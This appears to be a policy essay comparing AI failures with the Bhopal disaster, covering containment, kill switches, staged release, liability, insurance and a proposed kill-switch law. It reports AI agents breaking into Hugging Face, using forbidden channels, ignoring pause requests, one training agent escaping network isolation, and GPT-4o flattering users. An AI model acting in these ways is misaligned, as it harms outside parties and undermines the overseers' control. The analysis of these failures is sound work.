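The break-ins also took much longer to detect than a gas leak. People in Bhopal woke with burning eyes and knew at once that something was wrong. At least two of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only when the company told them. A failure that goes unnoticed may do little harm at first, but it leaves more time for stolen passwords to be reused.

### What the incidents cannot show

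Nobody can tell from these cases how often AI models do such things. Most became public because a developer searched its own records and reported what it found. A company that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked. The available rates also differ widely. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006 that might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. The rate in the British test was about one in five, but that test used a single model with an open connection and may have counted milder actions.

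Most of the incidents happened in tests where a model was told to break into something and had its usual safeguards removed, so ordinary use should be safer. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three break-ins it had studied in depth. But the false tip came from a commercially available model that had not been told to attack anyone, so hacking tests don't account for all the incidents.

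The mild results also do not set an upper limit on damage. OpenAI's agents were looking for clues about a test score and expected to find them at a software company. No test of this kind has shown how much harm the same agents could do if someone directed them at a hospital or a power company.

METR's outside check on OpenAI's account was useful but narrow. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important was removed without an explicit note. METR had so many long records to read that it relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and it did not verify OpenAI's technical report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents'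 behavior*, wanted the kind of access that American crash investigators have, and a legal duty to grant it after serious incidents.

METR wants later investigations to go further and establish, among other things, whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine its four break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period when they happened.

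### Warning shots or normal accidents?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". The company sees the break-in as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through forbidden channels and do dangerous things that no one told them to do. It also expects other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar ability soon. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agrees that it was a major warning shot and writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

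Those who read the incident this way worry less about a repeat than about a deliberate version. FAI quotes Dean Ball, a vice-president at OpenAI, who expects criminals to deploy swarms of agents with tools and training that the July agents lacked. METR's findings give him some support. Together the agents achieved things that none could have managed alone, partly because some risked their own tasks to run experiments that gathered information for the rest. But the swarm was also clumsy. Agents blocked one another's work, ignored requests to pause, and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

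In an August 2026 essay, FAI takes a calmer view. It borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that even flawless management cannot prevent every failure in a highly complex system. Perrow thought society might therefore have to redesign or abandon some technologies. FAI concludes instead that a society can reasonably decide that occasional accidents are less of a burden than rebuilding the technology, and can learn from each accident how to prevent the next. After the Morris worm, computer scientists set up the first emergency response team for the internet. FAI wants similar teams for AI agents, and fears that banning whole categories of experiment would slow progress without making anyone safer.

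The events of July offer evidence for both views. Companies did learn from one another. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to run a search, which uncovered break-ins it had missed for months. But OpenAI learned slowly from its own smaller accidents. Over six weeks, it responded to a sighting of the message board, a security alert and a crashed service by fixing the faults it understood and continuing to test.

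Learning from accidents is also a good policy only while the accidents are small. European governments learned from Bhopal to keep homes away from hazardous plants, but only after thousands of people had died. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the next serious AI failure will be as mild as those of 2026, and FAI is less relaxed about this than its title suggests. It accepts that purpose-built swarms would be far more dangerous than OpenAI's stray agents, and that hostile users will not publish reports on their methods. The response network set up after the Morris worm took until about 2005 to build, and FAI doubts that there will be that much time again.

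## What can limit an AI failure if distance cannot?

A developer can limit an AI failure by controlling what a model connects to, what it may change, how many people use it at first and how fast staff can switch it off. Most of these measures have a rough equivalent at a chemical plant. The exception is withdrawing a model after it has spread, because a plant can close a valve but cannot recall gas that has already escaped.

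| Chemical plant | AI counterpart | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed tank | Computers cut off from the internet | A model has to leave isolation before most people can use it |
| Smaller stock of the toxic chemical | Limits on what an agent may read or change | An agent can gain more access, but a tank cannot refill itself |
| Pilot plant | Release to a few users first | A small trial misses rare faults, and may measure the wrong thing |
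| Buffer zone | Divided networks and several suppliers | Models from different suppliers make many of the same mistakes |
| None | Shutdown or rollback of every copy | It works only on copies the developer controls |

### Isolation from the internet

Isolation is easiest during training, when a model has no customers and can learn from stored data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company changed its precautions after the break-in at Hugging Face. Frontier training now has no live internet access. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of containment. One restricts what the model may do, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and the outermost cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

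Such barriers can have gaps that their owner does not know about. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was tightening its isolation and network access. On 20 September, an agent in training still sent questions to a chatbot on the internet through a flaw in the network settings. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It also has its strongest models search for ways out, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found new paths to the internet.

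Two barriers help most when no single cause can defeat both. If each fails independently once in 100 attempts, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a single oversight can disable both, the second adds almost no protection. At Bhopal, three separate protective systems were all out of use on the same night.

An AI model is also harder to keep isolated than a chemical in a tank. Union Carbide could sell Sevin while keeping the methyl isocyanate (MIC) used to make it on its own site, but an AI company sells the use of the model itself. At OpenAI, isolation ends before a model goes on sale, when staff start using it in their ordinary work. There it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. From then on, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, software that blocks dangerous requests, and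 monitoring.

### Limits on what an agent may access

Chemical companies can reduce the worst case by storing less. In 2009 Bayer, by then the owner of Bhopal's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, announced that it would cut the plant's stock of MIC by 80%. An explosion there had killed two workers the year before. In the rough calculation for Bhopal, the concentration falls to 5 ppm at 10 km. Releasing a fifth as much gas over the same 90 minutes would shorten that distance to about 2.7 km.

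For an AI agent, the equivalent of the chemical stock is everything its permissions let it read, change or delete. An agent that can only draft emails cannot delete a company's accounts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in early 2026. The country's computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and completely delete emails or production data. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. OpenClaw would be just as likely to misunderstand an instruction on a machine with nothing important on it, but the mistake would do little damage.

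The comparison with a chemical tank fails when an agent uses its access to get more. A tank built for 8 tonnes of MIC will never hold 40, but an agent that finds a password can enter any system that password unlocks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept gaining access in this way. To know how much damage an agent could do, a company therefore has to count the systems the agent is permitted to use and any others it could reach with passwords and keys it could obtain.

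### Staged release

Before building a full-sized factory, chemical engineers often run the process in a small pilot plant. OpenAI similarly moves models from research to staff use and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. IT Brief New Zealand reports a case in which this worked. During a limited, monitored release inside the company, a model built for long tasks began taking actions that its users had not authorised. OpenAI withdrew it, added tests based on the incidents, rebuilt parts of the monitoring and then let staff use it again with restrictions.

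The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, passed a small trial. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

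OpenAI did not say how many people encountered the GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. GPT-4o was the default model and the update was fully live for a whole weekend, so it probably reached well over 100 million people, but this is a guess from the weekly total.

Nobody seems to have measured the lasting harm either. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Restoring the old version stopped more of this advice, but it didn't help anyone who had already left a job or stopped taking a medicine because ChatGPT's replies supported the idea. The number of such people is unknown and may be small.

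The trial missed the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the model because users in the trial had responded well. It has since promised to block releases over such problems even when the metrics look good.

A small trial can also miss a fault because the fault is rare. If it appears in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that a trial of n conversations catches it at least once is

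1 − (1 − p)^n

A trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 100,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 300,000 conversations. At 500 million conversations a week, the same fault would appear about 5,000 times a week. Chemical pilot plants can also miss dangers, because a small vessel loses heat easily and may stay cool during a reaction that would run out of control in a large tank.

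### Divided networks and varied suppliers

Keeping computer systems disconnected can limit a digital failure much as a buffer zone limits a chemical one. If a hospital keeps its infusion pumps on a separate network from its email, an intruder who gets into the email still has to break into the pumps' network. Maersk recovered from NotPetya because one office happened to be disconnected, and a company that divides its network creates such a gap on purpose. These gaps tend to disappear, as buffer zones do, because each new connection is useful to somebody and looks harmless by itself.

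Using several suppliers protects customers when one supplier fails. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI changed how it monitored its own computers, and all its services slowed badly or stopped for more than four hours. The company ran hundreds of clusters around the world, but it had made the same change to all of them. A customer who could switch to another company's model would have lost very little.

A second supplier gives less protection against wrong answers than against outages. A rival's servers did not receive OpenAI's change, but its models have probably learned from much of the same text, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A bank that wants to keep its customer service online should consider a second AI supplier, but if its main worry is bad loan decisions, a person or a simple rule that does not depend on a language model may protect it better.

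### Stopping every copy at once

A company that runs all copies of a model on its own servers can stop them from one place. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes such a system, which OpenAI built for its research. The system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. The remaining delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

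If Control Room breaks down, the models stop. Engineers call this design fail-safe, and a common example is a valve that needs power to stay open and closes when the power fails. The protective equipment at Bhopal, by contrast, could protect people only while it was running.

Control Room addresses the slowest part of the response on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed that day. If a 35-second halt had been available as soon as a person began checking, the agent could have been offline in under 20 minutes instead of almost three hours. Most of the remaining time is needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. OpenAI now has the system stop a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

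Public products are harder to stop than research jobs. OpenAI needed about a day to replace the GPT-4o update because it had to keep ChatGPT running in the meantime. Switching a product off can be much quicker, but every customer then loses it. In June 2026 the American government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that by 13 June Anthropic had disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

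Such a shutdown becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on a model. A week without a model that only writes marketing copy is a nuisance, but shutting down one that helps run a power grid could do more harm than the fault. A hazard may exist before anyone adopts a product, as in the chemical-plant analogy, but wide adoption can still make the hazard harder to remove.

### When does a halt help?

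Halting an AI model remedies a failure only if someone notices the failure, the developer still controls every copy of the model, and somebody can undo what it did. Even when the damage is permanent, the ability to halt the model is worth having because it may prevent further damage.

| Failure | Does anyone notice? | Does the developer control every copy? | Can anyone undo the effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
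| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Within three days | Yes | The software, but not what users did on its advice |
| OpenAI training agent, September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | Yes | No one can recall the questions it sent |
| Anthropic's break-ins, 2026 | After as long as seven months | Yes | Partly |
| Misuse of published weights | Perhaps | No | Depends on the misuse |
| Misuse of stolen weights | Perhaps not | No | Depends on the misuse |
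| Leak of dangerous information | Perhaps | Often, but it makes little difference | Rarely |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the copies. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install the update, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old file. The developer also loses control if the weights are stolen, and it may not know about the theft.

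Shutting down a model does not take back information it has already leaked. If a model on a company's own servers explains to someone how to make a nerve agent, the company can stop every copy within a minute, but the person still has the instructions. Passwords are an exception, since changing a stolen password makes it worthless.

### Plans for an AI emergency

Plans for a catastrophic AI failure have to allow for the possibility that the system is stopped too late. China has put AI security on a national list of emergencies to monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues propose ways to prepare for AI disasters that would kill or injure at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. They give the most attention to an AI system that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction and one that escapes its developer's control and copies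 itself.

Their proposals follow the four phases in China's emergency law:

- **Prevention.** Developers commit in advance to particular safeguards, which take effect when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. Companies share warnings with one another and set up a direct channel to the authorities.
- **Monitoring.** Developers test their models regularly and watch for suspicious requests. Companies that rent out computing power look for signs that an AI system is copying itself.
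- **Response.** Developers fix the fault, or suspend the model for both the public and their own staff. Computing providers cut off the machines that an escaped system needs.
- **Recovery.** Investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and everyone involved rehearses for the next emergency.

Cutting off computing power offers some protection even after a developer has lost control of a model's weights. Most people would have to rent the chips to run the model, and a provider can end the rental. But the provider has to recognise the dangerous customer among thousands of ordinary ones, and it cannot stop a government or criminal group that owns the few chips needed.

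The prevention measures depend on companies keeping their promises. Zhang and colleagues note that 20 companies agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and that eight have not. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore want regulators to make such policies compulsory. The response measures have hardly been tested. In one of the paper's examples, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in 2024, but the problem was an embarrassment, not a disaster.

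Officials can tell people near a leaking chemical tank to evacuate upwind, but they could not tell the possible victims of an escaped AI system where to go. They could instead tell hospitals and power companies to disconnect from the internet temporarily, which would protect those that had practised working without it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law in the United States requires an AI company to be able to stop its own models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would create such a requirement. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

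The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. It covers companies that offer such a system to others as an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them.

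After a serious incident, the department could order a company to slow the system down or shut it off. The company could ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be ready to move customers to a backup or an earlier version.

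*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which the government had to use an export law. The bill may not apply to either. As *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out, an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the break-in began in a test with an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer a test, but the bill does not settle the point.

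The bill fits the June shutdown no better. It allows emergency orders only after an incident, such as deaths, $100 million in damage, or a system that hides its actions from monitoring or pursues goals nobody gave it. The government's known complaint about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was about who could use them. Unless officials could also point to an incident, they would still need the export law.

The bill mostly excludes open-weight models because it covers companies that provide a system as a service. The department would have to consider how companies distribute weights when it updates the definitions, so it could try to widen them. But the department still could not enable a developer to stop copies on other people's machines.

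The 15-day reporting period is also long compared with existing rules. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the European Union's voluntary code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The agents' attack on Hugging Face's servers lasted about three days.

The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If that fails, he would have to reintroduce it, but as the fourth-ranking member of a Democratic majority.

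### Defences beyond the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse downstream of the model, in the systems that an attacker has to get past. They argue that a model often lacks the information to recognise misuse, since a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a scammer. An email filter that checks the link, or a bank that questions an unusual payment, is better placed to detect the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems.

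Downstream defences work even against a model that nobody can recall. A spam filter stops a fraudulent email whether a closed model, an open one or a person wrote it. Some also work after dangerous information has leaked. Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs materials, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply them.

The objection is that defenders must then protect every connected system at once, while an attacker needs only one weak point. Suppose that 10,000 organisations are under attack and each has a 99.9% chance of resisting. On average, ten will fail, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000. No realistic improvement in security would prevent every break-in.

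But resilience does not require preventing every break-in. If ten of 10,000 organisations fail separately, the failures are bad for those ten but bearable for everyone else, provided the ten have backups and the damage does not spread. The objection is much stronger if all 10,000 use the same vulnerable program, or if one of the ten supplies software to the rest. Many could then fail together, as copies of a model with a shared flaw can.

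Defenders are also short of time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives them an advantage in finding and fixing weaknesses, but that it may be brief. Open-weight models follow the closed ones within months, and many organisations take longer than that to replace old software. The paper calls on governments to require developers, hosting companies, businesses and users each to secure the systems they control. The British cyber agency found that good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the defences exist, but it also means that the victims had not put them in place despite decades of advice.

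It therefore makes sense to first protect the systems whose failure could kill people, in ways that don't depend on recognising an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, imagines a thermostat attack. A relay that disconnects a transformer before it overheats would work against this attack regardless of who sent the commands. The neighbourhood might lose electricity for an evening, but the transformer would survive.

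## Who bears the harm, and does that make developers careful?

Companies and governments are more likely to pay for safeguards if they would suffer from the accidents themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that governments would, because AI accidents mostly harm the country that failed to prevent them.

### The claim that AI accidents are local

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that American mines, meatpackers and steamboat owners once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the harm from accidents and could not easily judge the risk beforehand. These races ended when regulation made the companies pay for accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety and commercial success already go together in self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to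 sell its self-driving unit. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so the companies have had less reason to change them.

Narayanan and Kapoor then apply the same reasoning to countries. A government that regulates the adoption of AI badly will cause accidents "primarily locally", so it cannot push the harm onto its rivals and has no obvious reason to compete with them by lowering safety standards. They compare AI to nuclear power rather than to nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not reactors, whose dangers fell on the people living near them. Public opposition then held the nuclear power industry back in many countries. They accept that a government might still tolerate accidents at home to help its AI companies win, but in 2025 they saw no sign of one doing so.

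The claim covers only accidents from the use of otherwise benign applications. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misuse separately, including cyberattacks on other countries, and leave out military AI. They class an agent that escapes and copies itself as misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

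### Which AI accidents are local?

A self-driving car fits the claim well because it can injure only people on the streets where a regulator has let it drive, and the regulator can withdraw permission. California withdrew Cruise's permission in 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Hospital software fits too. When Epic's program missed cases of sepsis, the victims were patients of the hospitals that had chosen to use it. Epic sold the same program to hospitals in many places, but each hospital had its own reasons to check it.

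The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder case. ChatGPT is a benign application, and the update made it flatter users all over the world. A foreign government could have banned ChatGPT, as Italy briefly did in 2023, but it had no say over an update that OpenAI released and withdrew within five days.

The claim applies least well when a laboratory's agents harm an outsider, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, which had not adopted the models that attacked it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that they never meant their claim to cover a security test, but then it offers no reassurance about such accidents, in which the developer's government may have the least reason to act. Nuclear power has the same problem. British voters had no influence over Soviet reactors, yet fallout from Chernobyl led to restrictions on some British sheep farms that lasted until 2012.

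A government that counts only harm to its own citizens may not require a precaution even when the total benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and prevents an average of $50 million of harm, but only a tenth of that harm would fall in the developer's own country. The government counts a benefit of only $5 million, so it does not require the precaution. A company that had to compensate every victim would pay for the precaution wherever the victims lived. Liability can therefore protect victims abroad, provided that they can find the company, sue it and collect the money.

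### Local victims and a distant company

At Bhopal nearly all the victims lived in one city, but this did not make the people responsible for the plant careful. Union Carbide, the American parent company, owned 50.9% of the Indian subsidiary. Tyabji (2012), in *Hazard Concerns*, describes a disagreement between the two companies over how much methyl isocyanate (MIC) to store. The Indian managers wanted to store only the small amount needed for production. The parent company planned to sell MIC to other customers in Asia, and the plant got large tanks.

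Officials much closer to the danger also failed. Broughton reports that the local government knew of safety problems at the plant but did not want to burden a struggling company that employed so many people. A local government has reason to regulate a plant that could harm its residents, but it may hold back to protect their jobs.

American lawyers began suing Union Carbide four days after the leak. Krishnan (2020), in *Bhopal in the Federal Courts*, counts 145 cases in federal courts across the United States, which judges combined into one proceeding in New York. India passed a law making its government the sole representative of the victims, and the government also chose to sue in New York.

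In 1986 Judge John Keenan of the Southern District of New York sent the claims to India (*In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster*). He applied *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that a court elsewhere could hear more conveniently. Most of the witnesses and documents were in India, and Indian agencies had licensed and inspected the plant. The victims' lawyers warned that American companies would face a lower standard abroad than at home. Keenan acknowledged this danger but ranked India's interest in protecting its citizens well above the American interest in deterring multinationals from exporting dangerous technology.

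Keenan attached three conditions to his decision, and an appeal court removed two of them the next year. One of the two would have made Union Carbide agree in advance that American courts could enforce an Indian judgment. According to a digest of the Second Circuit's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987), the judges thought this unnecessary because foreign judgments are generally enforceable under New York law.

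India then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, with encouragement from the Supreme Court of India, the two sides settled for $470 million, about 14% of the claim. The court's decision in *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) explains why its judges had thought a settlement wise. Union Carbide's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, a little over $60 million at the time. The judges worried that, to collect more, India would have to return to the American courts, where the company could argue that Indian liability law was unfairly strict, a problem that judges in New York had dismissed.

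Union Carbide's shares rose 7% on news of the settlement, which suggests that investors had feared worse. Broughton reports that families of the dead received an average of $2,200. He also cites an estimate that compensation at the rate American courts awarded to asbestos victims would have cost more than $10 billion, the value of the company.

The settlement was also based on too few victims. The court had allowed for about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries, but the Indian government later counted 5,295 deaths and 527,894 minor injuries. In 2010 the government asked the court to make Union Carbide's successors pay an extra $952 million, according to DW's *India*. The court refused in 2023 and criticised the government for never buying the medical insurance that a 1991 ruling had required for about 100,000 people at risk of later illness. The same ruling had made the government responsible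 for any shortfall, so Indian taxpayers and the victims themselves bore costs that the company had caused.

The industry changed even though the payments were small. Tyabji reports that by 1994 nearly every other producer of MIC had stopped storing it in bulk; the exception was the sister plant in West Virginia. Regulators had tightened the rules after Bhopal, and companies had good reason to fear a similar disaster even if it would cost them little in court.

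### What neighbours can learn and vote on

In 1985 a leak at the Bhopal plant's sister plant, in the town of Institute, sent about 135 people for treatment. Congress responded to both accidents with a right-to-know law in 1986. Companies must tell local officials and the fire department which hazardous chemicals they hold above certain amounts, and must report serious leaks immediately. Local committees write emergency plans, and residents can ask to see the information. Residents can use the law to argue with a company, but it does not limit how much of a chemical the company may store.

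The plant's neighbours in Institute argued for decades. In 1994 its new owner, Rhône-Poulenc, refused them a site visit and the data they wanted. An analysis based on public information estimated that feeding MIC straight into two of the production lines would probably reduce storage by more than 70%. Bayer, a later owner, gave up MIC in 2011, after a fatal explosion, a federal inspection and a decision to drop the pesticides it was used for. The campaign probably helped, but Tyabji gives at least as much weight to the explosion, which alarmed richer towns nearby.

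Residents of Manchester, Texas, had more leverage over the same company, Rhône-Poulenc, because its plant there needed a permit that they could challenge. After a leak in 1992 sent at least 27 people to hospital, the company agreed to pay for a safety audit by an expert the residents chose.

A distant victim of an AI failure has no equivalent source of information. Hugging Face could not have looked up which companies were testing hacking agents that might attack it. Even afterwards, outsiders know only part of what happened. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to Californian investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had made only 27 public. Many of the others may have affected nobody outside the company, but the public cannot check.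 Potential victims also have no permit to challenge or town meeting to attend, and they are hard to organise before an accident because they could be anyone with a connected computer.

People who live near a data centre have a say over the building. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Of the measures they approved, five ban all data centres and twelve ban some. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require extra review of certain developments.

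The reported reasons for opposing data centers concern the buildings rather than the models running inside them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and opponents also objected to the sites' water use. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control.

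These votes support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since local burdens led to political resistance, as they had with nuclear power. But a ban would do little to protect a town from a dangerous model, because the company can run the model elsewhere and the model can reach the town's computers just as easily from there.

### Why one flaw is hard to insure

Insurance can make companies careful even when regulators do not, because an insurer can charge more for a badly run business or refuse to cover it. Insurers can afford to cover disasters because a disaster rarely strikes all their clients at once. An explosion at a chemical plant in Texas does not make one in Germany more likely, so premiums from both plants can help pay for an explosion at either.

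Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million in total. If the claims are independent, $200 million is enough in more than 99.8% of years. If the companies all depend on one AI model and a flaw causes all the claims at once, the insurer needs $10 billion. The average loss is the same, $100,000 per client per year, but someone has to set aside an extra $9.8 billion. If investors want 5% a year for tying up that money, this adds $490,000 to each client's annual premium, nearly five times the expected loss.

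Insurers normally deal with large risks by passing some of them to reinsurers, which insure the insurers and spread the risk around the world. This works for earthquakes, but it works badly when one fault in a widely used product hits clients everywhere at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company using AI, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses together.

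Insurers have since begun to withdraw coverage for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies (which cover injury and damage to other people) and professional liability policies (which cover mistakes in the policyholder's work).

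Many companies may not know whether they have cover. Most insurers' policies did not mention AI in September, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, so insurers and companies may have to argue about cover after a loss. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the wording of new exclusions too, and points out that businesses now use AI for ordinary tasks such as drafting marketing material and screening job applicants. John Doyle, head of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but his concern is reasonable if almost every claim will soon involve some use of AI.

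Insurance exclusions could make the businesses that use AI more cautious, since they would have to pay for its mistakes themselves. That would slow adoption, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The exclusions would affect developers less, because a customer's insurance policy does not determine what happens inside a laboratory before a model goes on sale.

### Proposals to make developers pay

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that liability should apply to the development of frontier AI as well as its use, and that American law already allows some of this. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat owner had failed to take reasonable care by not providing a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent even if its rivals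 were equally careless. They think courts could use voluntary safety standards to decide what care is reasonable, but a judge would still have to agree.

The operator of a nuclear plant can be liable for harm that someone else causes if poor security made it possible. Applied to AI, this rule would give developers a strong reason to protect their model weights, since they would have to pay for harm caused with stolen weights.

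The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap could persuade AI companies to accept strict safety rules, and note that the nuclear cap helps victims receive money quickly. But a cap tied to available insurance suits AI poorly while insurers are withdrawing, because it would be lowest where cover is hardest to buy. A company that could cause $10 billion of harm but would never pay more than $500 million has to worry about only a twentieth of the worst case, and the victims would bear the rest, as many did at Bhopal.

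### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

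OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company also pointed to its published reports and improved safeguards. Other companies' models did break into outside systems too, but the tugboat case shows that common practice is not always a defence.

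Bonta relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. It allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. The total would be only $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, but it could be far higher if the court counted every person whom OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, and asks for court orders to change them. These remedies would probably affect the company's behaviour more than the penalties, unless the court counts a very large number of violations.

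His other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Lawyers have traditionally used this idea against local problems such as smoke and foul water. Applying it to AI would help people at risk who do not live near the developer. But the claim is difficult to make because the agents attacked a few companies, and the danger Bonta describes to the wider public, including to critical infrastructure, has not yet led to harm.

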